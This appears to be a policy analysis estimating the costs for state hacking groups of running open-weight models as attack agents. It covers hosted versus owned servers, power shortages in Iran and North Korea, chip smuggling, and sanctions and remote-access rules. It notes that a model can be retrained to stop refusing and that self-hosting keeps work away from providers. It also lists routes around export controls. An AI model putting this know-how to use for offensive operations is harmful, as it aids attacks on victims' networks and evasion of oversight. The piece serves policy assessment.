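| | Cost of the six hours of work | Cost of keeping the capacity for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | $1,100 to $1,850 | Nothing |
| Three rented servers | $990 to $1,640 | $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
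| Three owned servers | $310 to $620 | $475,000 to $950,000 |

The middle column understates the differences between the three options because it excludes server costs before and after the work. A group that rented the servers for a week to install the model, test its harness and carry out the runs would pay $29,000 to $48,000.

If the agents don't all have to run at once, the group could use one server and finish in about 17 hours. Owning that server would cost $158,000 to $317,000 a year. All 30 agents might also be able to share one server at once if they ran more slowly, since it would probably have enough memory.

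Running this model on older chips would cost much more. At the best H200 figure in SemiAnalysis' comparisons, an owner would pay about $5,700 for the same work, roughly four times Moonshot's price.

### When owning pays

An owned server costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. It becomes cheaper than hosted use when the group keeps it busy for more than a certain share of the time:

break-even utilisation = owned cost per million tokens at full load ÷ hosted price per million tokens

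SemiAnalysis publishes the owned cost of GLM-5.2 in *Agentic inference costs* and of V4-Pro in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*. With a cloud company's costs, the break-even points are:

| Model | Owned, at full load | Hosted | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $0.03 | $0.46 | About 7% |
| Kimi K3 on B300s | $0.10 | $0.48 | About 21% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.008 to $0.018 | $0.012 | About two-thirds at best |
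| Kimi K3 on H200s | $1.88 or more | $0.48 | Never |

The comparison is rough because the prices come from different months and the tests required different speeds. SemiAnalysis also warns that its figures for some arrangements count only some of the chips involved, which would make the owned cost look too low. If a buyer paid twice as much for hardware, the percentages would double.

A group running Kimi K3 would have to run a batch of 30 agents almost every day to reach 21 percent utilisation. If it ran one batch a week, it would use the servers about 3 percent of the time, and each batch would cost about $9,100 instead of $1,440. The group would pay the extra $7,700 or so per batch to keep the work away from a provider.

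An intelligence service could spread this cost by using the same servers between attacks to search stolen documents or translate messages. Several hacking groups could also share the servers, though each would have to trust whoever ran them, which would probably be its own government.

V4-Pro is different because DeepSeek's price is close to what a large company would spend on the hardware. A group would have almost no financial reason to host V4-Pro itself, so hosting it would suggest that the group wanted privacy or a modified model.

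These costs also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' November cost figure for GLM-5.2 on B200s was 53 percent lower than its 2 October figure. A group that already owned the chips could get much of that reduction by installing new software.

### Electricity and a thousand agents

Quilici and colleagues ran more than 1,000 chips of several types on about 2 megawatts, which is roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, an eight-chip server would draw about 16 kilowatts, and three servers would draw about 48 kilowatts.

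The 30 runs would use about 270 kilowatt-hours and cost $27, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running all three servers for a year would use about 420 megawatt-hours and cost $42,000. Electricity is therefore a small part of the total cost, although the building still needs a reliable power supply and enough cooling.

Newer chips can also run more agents on the same power. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, one megawatt supported about 2,600 agents on H200s, 21,000 on B300s and 61,000 on GB300s, which Nvidia links in racks of 72 (Vaughan, 2026, *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*).

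The choice of model and speed matters far more for a thousand agents than for thirty:

| 1,000 agents at once | Chips | Power | Owned cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 10 agents per eight B300s | 800 | 1.6 MW | $15.8 million |
| Kimi K3, 96 slower agents per sixteen B200s | 176 | 0.35 MW | $2.7 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 384 agents per eight B300s | 24 | 0.05 MW | $475,000 |

These estimates again use a cloud company's costs. The middle row assumes that SemiAnalysis' 96-agent test used 16 chips, the minimum for running Kimi K3 on B200s according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). If the test used more chips, the group would need more too.

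With V4-Pro, the three servers from the earlier example could support all thousand agents, though responses would often be slow. Few groups could use that many agents if people still had to check each one's findings.

### Cheap or private

Hosted use is cheap because many customers share the same hardware, but it makes the group rely on a provider again. Buying servers avoids this but raises the cost from a few thousand dollars to several hundred thousand, most of which pays for hours when the servers are idle.

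Renting whole servers avoids the purchase, but the group's account with the owner will show a very conspicuous amount of computing.

Self-hosting also takes skilled staff. Lambda, a cloud company, explains how to run Kimi K3 on two servers, a setup that needs a specialised network between them and about 1.9 terabytes of shared storage. When Moonshot released the weights, vLLM could run the model only with special pre-release packages. Quilici and colleagues found vLLM "completely unusable" for long agent sessions on AMD's chips in the first week.

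After hours of work, Kimi K3 runs that moved their caches into ordinary memory sometimes produced corrupted text and eventually crashed the chips. Corrupted text could ruin an operation, since an agent might send a garbled command to a victim's machine.

Two engineers at an assumed $100,000 a year each would add $200,000 a year to the cost of the servers. But companies that serve these models publish their fixes and installation instructions, so a group that waits a month or two gets much of the engineering work for free.

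Commey uses Kimi K3 as an example of a model that becomes useful to someone only once they have what they need to run it. A hacker content to use a hosted copy could do so almost immediately, but one who insists on privacy may need months to obtain servers and get them working.

### Who can afford the best open-weight models

Thirty long runs of Kimi K3 on a hosted service cost less than $2,000, even at the top of the cost range, and a group could start with one run. TeamT5's view that the model is too expensive for state hackers is therefore wrong for hosted use.

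An intelligence service that can pay for hundreds of staff can probably also find the engineers and the $500,000 to $1 million a year for servers that self-hosting requires, but a contractor may not be able to. The Chinese start-up that sold hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000 would have needed two to four sales a year to pay for one B300 server, even if its costs were as low as a cloud company's.

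The model can be easier to run than advice for businesses suggests. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which would cost at least $1.3 million a year to own, and GMI Cloud tells most teams to use a hosted service. This advice is meant for companies with many users who expect quick answers, while a group running a few agents overnight can accept much slower ones.

The claim is weakest if it covers all the best open-weight models, because GLM-5.3 needs far less hardware. GMI Cloud advertises H200s at $2.60 an hour each, so renting a server with eight of them would cost about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month. Owning one would cost a large company about $85,000 a year. The start-up could plausibly have afforded that.

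Smaller models lower the cost further. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small, locally run models achieved competitive results at penetration testing. These models won't match Kimi K3.1 Pro on a long attack, but a group could run one on a single graphics card for routine work and keep the more expensive model for the steps that need it.

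## Whether countries short of chips and electricity can run these systems

A hacking unit needs only a few servers to host a large open-weight model, and a country with rolling blackouts can still power those. Iran can't generate enough electricity for its homes and factories, and North Korea has much less electricity than Iran. Getting the chips, repairing them and protecting them from air strikes is harder than powering them. American sanctions bar companies from selling advanced AI chips to Iran, and North Korea faces even broader trade bans.

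### Iran's electricity shortage

In June, the research centre of Iran's parliament projected that the country would be 13,640 megawatts short of electricity at the summer peak. It expected the grid to supply at most about 68,420 megawatts and demand to exceed 81,000, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026). In mid-July, temperatures of around 41°C pushed demand above 75,500 megawatts, the Israeli business site CTech reported.

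Other official figures differ widely. State media put the peak gap at roughly 20,000 megawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran adds 668 MW of generating capacity in a week* (2026). Iran Daily's *Iran to import 300 MW from northern neighbors for summer peak* reported that Energy Minister Abbas Aliabadi said before the summer that Iran had no deficit in electricity production, though he had an obvious reason to reassure people. The parliamentary estimate falls between the two and has separate figures for supply and demand, so it is probably the best one to use.

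The war worsened the shortage but didn't cause it, since the projected deficit was about 1,100 megawatts smaller than the previous year's. American and Israeli strikes between 28 February and 8 April badly damaged more than 7,000 megawatts of power plants, about 7 percent of Iran's capacity. By June, engineers had restored more than 2,500 megawatts, a deputy energy minister said in Anadolu Agency's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. In August, Aliabadi said the war had deprived Iran of 4,200 megawatts, according to Vesti.az's *Война лишила Иран 4200 МВт электрогенерирующих мощностей* (2026). That figure may exclude some of the plants already repaired. He expected all the damaged plants to be working by next summer.

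In the autumn, the main problem was fuel. Iran has struggled to restore gas-processing capacity damaged by strikes on the South Pars field in March, according to The National's *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026). The head of the national electricity company announced rolling cuts from 22 November. Some areas would lose power for about two hours every other day, and others for up to two hours daily (Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*). Four days later, Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock* reported that the energy crisis had left millions without electricity and hundreds of thousands out of work.

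### How much electricity the servers need

An AI server with eight chips draws about 16 kilowatts. Suppose cooling and electrical losses add half as much again, for a total of 24 kilowatts. Then:

share of the shortfall = number of servers × 0.024 megawatts ÷ 13,640 megawatts

For comparison, Iran generates nearly 399 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Energy Institute figures that Iran International cites. That averages about 45,500 megawatts, or roughly half a kilowatt for each of its about 90 million people, including industrial use.

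| | Chips | Load with cooling | Share of the summer shortfall | Average use of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 24 kW | 0.0002% | 50 people |
| Ten servers | 80 | 240 kW | 0.002% | 500 people |
| A hundred servers | 800 | 2.4 MW | 0.02% | 5,000 people |
| A large training run | 29,000 | 87 MW | 0.6% | 170,000 people |
| A national AI service | 144,000 | 432 MW | 3.2% | 850,000 people |

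A hundred servers could run about a thousand Kimi K3 agents at a good speed, far more than most hacking units could supervise. Disconnecting all hundred servers would barely reduce Iran's electricity shortage.

The training run in the table uses 10^26 arithmetic operations. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, a January 2025 American rule used that threshold to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 can achieve in training, the run would take 29,000 chips 100 days and require 87 megawatts at one site, almost without interruption.

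The estimate for the national service is based on 9 million people using Kimi K3, with 2 percent of them having an agent working at the busiest moment and ten agents per server. The same service might need only 11 megawatts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which requires much less hardware per agent.

Iran's leaders could find even 432 megawatts if they wanted to. The country added 668 megawatts of generating capacity in a single week in July. But they would have to take the electricity from homes or factories that were already facing cuts. Running ten servers would not noticeably add to those cuts.

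### What cryptocurrency mining shows about scarce power

Iran has already had to decide whether to allocate scarce electricity to large-scale computing. It licensed cryptocurrency mining in 2019, partly because mining turned cheap energy into money that Iran could spend abroad despite sanctions. As blackouts spread in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for nearly four months. He said about 85 percent of it was unlicensed.

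The ban was easiest to enforce against licensed miners, whose locations the government knew. Illegal mining continued, and officials have since estimated its load at well over 1,000 megawatts, more than 400 times that of the hundred AI servers in the table. Electricity in Iran therefore goes to people who can hide their use, or who get cheap power and have a reason to use a lot of it, as well as to the users the government considers most important.

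A state hacking unit would have an advantage over an illegal miner, because its own government could exempt it from power cuts. Foreigners would also struggle to find it from its electricity use. One AI server with cooling draws about as much power as eight modern mining machines, and Iranian inspectors have missed many mining sites much larger than that.

Mining machines can't run language models, because their chips do only one kind of calculation. Power cuts also do less harm to mining than to hacking. A miner loses only the income from the hours without power, but an AI agent might lose its connection to a victim's network at a critical moment.

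### Power cuts and heat

A unit without an exemption could still plan around the cuts. Suppose its area loses power for two hours a day at an unpredictable time. A batch of agents that takes six hours then has a one in three chance of overlapping with a cut:

chance of an interruption = (6 + 2) ÷ 24 = 33%

If the cuts came every other day, the chance would be 17 percent. The harness can save each agent's history and resume later, although the model would have to reprocess it. If the electricity company publishes a timetable of cuts, the unit can avoid most interruptions by starting at the right time.

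Backup power for a small site is also practical. Running one server and its cooling for two hours takes 48 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars store. A diesel generator would burn roughly 15 litres of fuel to supply that. Military bases, hospitals and telephone exchanges already have backup power equipment, so a hacking unit could probably work from a building that has it.

The server gives off 16 kilowatts of heat, about as much as five household air conditioners can remove. An ordinary building can manage this, though the air conditioning must keep working through a Tehran heatwave. A site with thousands of chips needs industrial chillers, which are vulnerable and hard to replace. In Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says that destroying some of them can shut a data centre down completely.

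### The AI hardware Iran is known to have

Iran has bought AI chips despite the sanctions, but public sources don't give a reliable count. In March 2025, Vice-President Hossein Afshin unveiled a national AI platform developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Hossein Asadi of Sharif said the platform used an open-source framework and didn't depend on foreign companies' services, so it would work even if Iran's internet were completely disconnected. The public release was due around March 2026, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025).

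Afshin's office had spent a significant part of its resources on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Twelve universities and nearly 20 companies were connected to the platform, according to CISTC's *VP*. The government also planned three "GPU farms", including one in Tehran and one on Kish Island (ANA's *VP*), but had repeatedly postponed the first. Recorded Future found a target of early 2025, but in August 2025 Afshin promised to start all the GPUs in early October (ANA's *VP*, 2025).

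These announcements come from Iranian officials, who have an interest in making the country's AI programme look successful. *Artificial Intelligence in Iran* (Atwood, 2025) contrasts the official story of technological independence with the more fragmented reality of the country's data centres, supercomputers and digital labour. Iran did build a supercomputer called Simorgh for academic and commercial users, but its American chips must have come through the black market, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech*.

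On 6 April 2026, an air strike hit Sharif University of Technology's Information and Communication Technology Center. The university's president wrote in an open letter that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). State media said the damaged data centre supported Iran's AI platform (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). A Sharif professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

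The president's letter doesn't mention how many AI chips the strike destroyed, and the platform may have had other sites. Even if Iran lost most of its known academic hardware, the Revolutionary Guard could have servers elsewhere that it would have little reason to disclose.

### Buying and repairing restricted chips

Iranian buyers have paid three times the global price for GPUs on the grey market, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). The Iranian government initially spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but had earmarked only $115 million, according to the same article.

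A rough calculation shows what that money could buy. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. If Iran paid three times as much per chip, an eight-chip server would cost roughly $730,000. That estimate is probably too high, because the Chinese buyers may already have paid a premium.

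At that price, the $115 million would buy about 1,260 chips, or nearly 160 servers. That is enough for many hacking units but only about 4 percent of the chips needed for the training run in the table. Those chips would cost $2.6 billion.

Most documented smuggling cases involve China, but they indicate how many chips a single scheme can move. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors said a fake property company in Florida had helped send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Those chips would fill 50 eight-chip servers. Authorities stopped a separate attempt involving 50 newer H200s, enough for six such servers.

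Much larger schemes may have succeeded. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of organising $2.5 billion in illegal server sales to China, which he denies. An Iranian buyer would probably struggle to raise that much money, but a hacking unit would not need that much.

Iran has also obtained other sensitive equipment through third countries. The Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force imported about 1.8 tons of satellite antenna equipment from Shanghai in late 2025 through a company in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iran's Guards Used UAE Company to Buy Military Satellite Equipment* (Johnson, Cook and Sevastopulo, 2026). The case shows that the Guard can import restricted goods much bulkier than an AI server, though it isn't evidence that AI chips reached Iran the same way.

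Smuggled hardware is harder to keep working. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. At an invented but plausible failure rate of 9 percent of chips a year, an eight-chip server would have a 53 percent chance of losing at least one chip within a year. A company in Europe could ask for a replacement under warranty, but an Iranian hacking unit would need spares or another smuggled shipment.

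Sanctioned buyers may also have to accept older chips. In the Artificial Analysis test, the older H200s supported about an eighth as many agents per megawatt as B300s. The extra electricity hardly matters for a small unit, but the unit would have to buy and repair more hardware to do the same work.

Iran can't yet make its own AI chips. An Iranian company produces servers, and a project in the north-west aims to make extremely pure silicon wafers. Recorded Future describes the wafer project as the first step towards a domestic supply chain, but making a modern AI chip takes many harder steps after that.

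### Staff and network links

Iran loses many of the people who could run these systems. In a 2021 survey that Recorded Future cites, half of the Iranians in start-up communities and 44 percent of graduates planned to emigrate. They blamed low pay, censorship and unpredictable internet rules.

A hacking unit needs far fewer specialists than a national AI industry. Iran ranks 15th in the world for AI research publications, according to The National. The Iranian developer Part AI has published six open-source models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that it retrained on Persian. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes similar tools and skills. Keeping a very large model running across several servers is harder, but a unit could choose a smaller one.

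The internet blackouts seem to have affected state hackers much less than ordinary Iranians. According to Recorded Future, the 88-day blackout began on 8 January 2026, during the government's crackdown on protests. On 26 January, researchers first observed a new campaign by the Iranian group MuddyWater, so at least some of its operators must have had a working connection, either inside Iran or abroad.

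Running agents also takes little internet bandwidth, because requests to a self-hosted model don't have to leave the building and only the attack uses the outside connection. Downloading Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, or a courier could bring the files on a few disks.

*Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports that Iranian advocates of tighter internet controls want to copy China's system. Permanent restrictions might encourage more engineers to leave. They would also make local models more attractive to officials, because those models keep working when foreign services don't.

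### Exposure to air strikes

The attack on Sharif University is the clearest evidence that war can deprive Iran of computing power. A well-known university centre with a national AI role is easy to identify, and its equipment is concentrated in one place. The university's president said strikes had hit more than thirty educational and academic institutions in five weeks.

A few servers in an ordinary government building would be much harder to find. A unit could also spread its servers across several buildings, although H200 servers would have to stay in pairs to run Kimi K3. But a small unit might have no replacements, so one lucky strike could destroy all its servers.

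Iran's energy minister, Aliabadi, claimed that the country's electricity network was too dispersed for even a full-scale American attack to bring down, according to Press TV's *Energy minister* (2026). Iranian state media published the claim to show resilience in wartime, and even if it is true, some districts could still lose power. A hacking unit with its own generator would be less affected if the network failed.

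Data centres in other countries aren't necessarily safer. As Fortune reported in March, Iran itself attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

### North Korea

The South Korean government estimates that North Korea generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or around 2,850 megawatts on average. This is about a sixteenth of what Iran generates. Ten AI servers with cooling would use less than 0.01 percent of North Korea's electricity, and a hundred would use 0.08 percent. The training run in the table would use about 3 percent.

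Many North Koreans have power for only part of the day, but the government can reserve electricity for the military and for important sites in Pyongyang. Its hackers would probably get it too, since they bring in large sums. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. A server would cost much less than a thousandth of that, even at Iranian black-market prices.

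North Korea can't legally import the hardware, because a 2017 UN Security Council resolution bans the sale of industrial machinery and electrical equipment to the country, including computers and chips. The software that Genians found on Kimsuky's server is still the best public evidence of what North Korean hackers run inside the country, and it doesn't require a large machine.

North Korea might not need to run these systems on its own territory. According to American government advisories, thousands of North Korean IT workers live abroad, mostly in China and Russia, and many get remote jobs under false identities. Some hackers also work from abroad, where they can use local electricity and internet connections and could rent or buy hardware. Being abroad also makes them easier to disrupt if the host country wants to, because its police can raid a flat or cut off a connection. China and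 Russia have often been unwilling to do so.

### Russia

Russia generates roughly three times as much electricity as Iran, so a power shortage wouldn't prevent it from running a large data centre. Its main difficulty is getting chips. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has banned most chip sales to the country or required licences for them, which it often denies, according to Brian Burke, a lawyer Gerut interviewed.

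Russia still gets many foreign chips. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American. Most such parts are cheap, common and easier to smuggle than AI servers. But Recorded Future reports that in June 2025 Ukrainian specialists also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI module, in an upgraded attack drone.

The known cases don't show Russian groups finding self-hosting much easier than Iranian ones, as would be expected if electricity were the main obstacle. APT28 used a model on Hugging Face's servers, and the group resembling Midnight Blizzard used Claude. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that convenience and model quality matter more to these groups than the national power supply.

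### Renting computers abroad

A group in a country short of power and chips can avoid both shortages by renting a server abroad. The National reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft block Iranian customers from their cloud services. But Iranian groups have used Gemini and ChatGPT, so at least some of them can get accounts that providers don't connect with Iran.

American export rules, which were written for goods that cross a border, restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, says the rules don't clearly apply when a Chinese customer rents the same chips over the internet. Supporters of the bill it describes say the Commerce Department lacks authority to require a licence for such use (Office of Senator McCormick (2025)). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says entities under the Chinese Communist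 Party's control have already used American AI chips this way.

The bill would let the department extend existing controls to remote access if it decided that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). IAPS thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

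The bill would change less for Iran and North Korea than for China, because American sanctions already prohibit most business with them. Identifying the customer is the harder task. An October 2023 order required reports on foreign use of American cloud services, but the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. FDD Action wants the law to make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

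Such checks would catch careless customers and create records for investigators, but a state can prepare a convincing false identity. On 29 May, the US government imposed sanctions on an Iranian network that had posed as legitimate American businesses to buy technology for Iran's defence ministry. The network had defrauded dozens of American technology companies, according to Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* (2026). Checks are also easier to avoid for a single eight-chip server, which many small businesses rent, than for a large order. A new customer who wants 29,000 chips for 100 days will attract attention.

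### Help from China and Russia

China and Russia have both given Iran technology, but the documented help is mostly for surveillance and weapons. Recorded Future describes Russian facial recognition software, Russian parts and advice for drones, and Chinese systems for monitoring internet traffic. In May 2025, the Chinese and Iranian technology ministers also promised more cooperation on AI. None of this is evidence that either country has supplied servers for Iranian hackers.

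China could help these countries most, because it develops the strongest open-weight models, makes its own AI chips and has large data centres. A Chinese company could give an Iranian group access to a few servers without shipping anything. American customer checks wouldn't apply to the company's accounts, though the United States could impose sanctions on the company if it found out. The Iranian group would also leave a record in China of its targets.

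Russia is a less likely source of chips because it has trouble getting enough for itself, but it could help Iran with electricity. An official quoted in Iran Daily said the two countries could exchange up to 1,000 megawatts once they build the necessary lines. That much would cover about 7 percent of Iran's projected summer shortfall, though Iran would probably use it for homes and industry.

Different controls affect each way around the shortages:

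| Way around the shortage | Controls that can affect it | Main weakness for stopping a small unit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips through third countries | Export licences, checks on buyers, prosecution of smugglers | One hidden shipment can be enough |
| Renting servers abroad | Sanctions, identity checks by cloud companies, the proposed remote-access law | False identities, and hosts outside American jurisdiction |
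| Working from another country | Checks by employers, arrests and expulsions by the host country | The host may not cooperate |
| Chinese or Russian help | Sanctions on the companies involved | Neither government needs American permission |
| Downloading open weights | None after publication | Anyone can pass on a copy |

Export enforcement is improving. The US Commerce Department office responsible for it wants to double its workforce in fiscal year 2027, according to Gerut. But investigations usually take years, and officials prioritize cases involving China. Better enforcement would probably do more to raise the price Iran pays for a server and delay its delivery than to prevent the purchase.

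### When weak infrastructure does stop a state

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that Iran starts from "a position of deep structural weakness" in AI. He told The National that Iran lacks the stable electricity, modern grid and cooling systems that large data centres need. He accepts that Iran can smuggle small batches of older chips, but expects it to fall further behind Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can buy the newest chips directly.

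Soliman is right that power cuts would hinder large-scale AI development. A country that has to ration electricity can't easily supply a data centre with 87 megawatts for three months, let alone 432 megawatts permanently. A large site would also be an obvious target, and smugglers would have to bring in tens of thousands of chips. But Soliman goes too far in suggesting that power cuts will hinder even the most basic AI development. Ten servers need a generator and good air conditioning, which Iran has.

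Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that many countries without a leading AI developer can control how they run models, but that few can train new ones as fast as the United States and China, which control about 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced systems. This gap matters less to hackers who use open-weight models, because someone else has already paid for the training.

For deployments larger than a hacking unit's but smaller than a national programme, whether a country can run these systems depends more on chips than on electricity. A hundred servers would use only 2.4 megawatts but would cost Iran about $73 million at three times the assumed global price, nearly two-thirds of its earmarked AI budget. An intelligence service would have to show that a thousand agents were worth more than the drones or missiles the money could buy. Recorded Future's review of the war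 suggests that would be hard to show, since Iran did most of its damage with older methods that didn't depend on advanced AI.
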